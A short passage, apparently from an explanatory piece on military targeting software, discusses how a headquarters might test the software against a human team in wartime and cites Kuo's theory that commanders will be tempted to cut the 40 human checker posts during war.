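In wartime, the headquarters may not have a full year to run both teams. It could instead run them for a few weeks on a smaller sample, which would expose a bad system but could not prove that a system was very good. Meanwhile, it could use the software wherever it helped, with the old team checking the software's targets. Kuo's theory suggests that commanders will be most tempted to cut the 40 posts during a war, because every other unit will be asking for people. Replacing those people would also take longest then.
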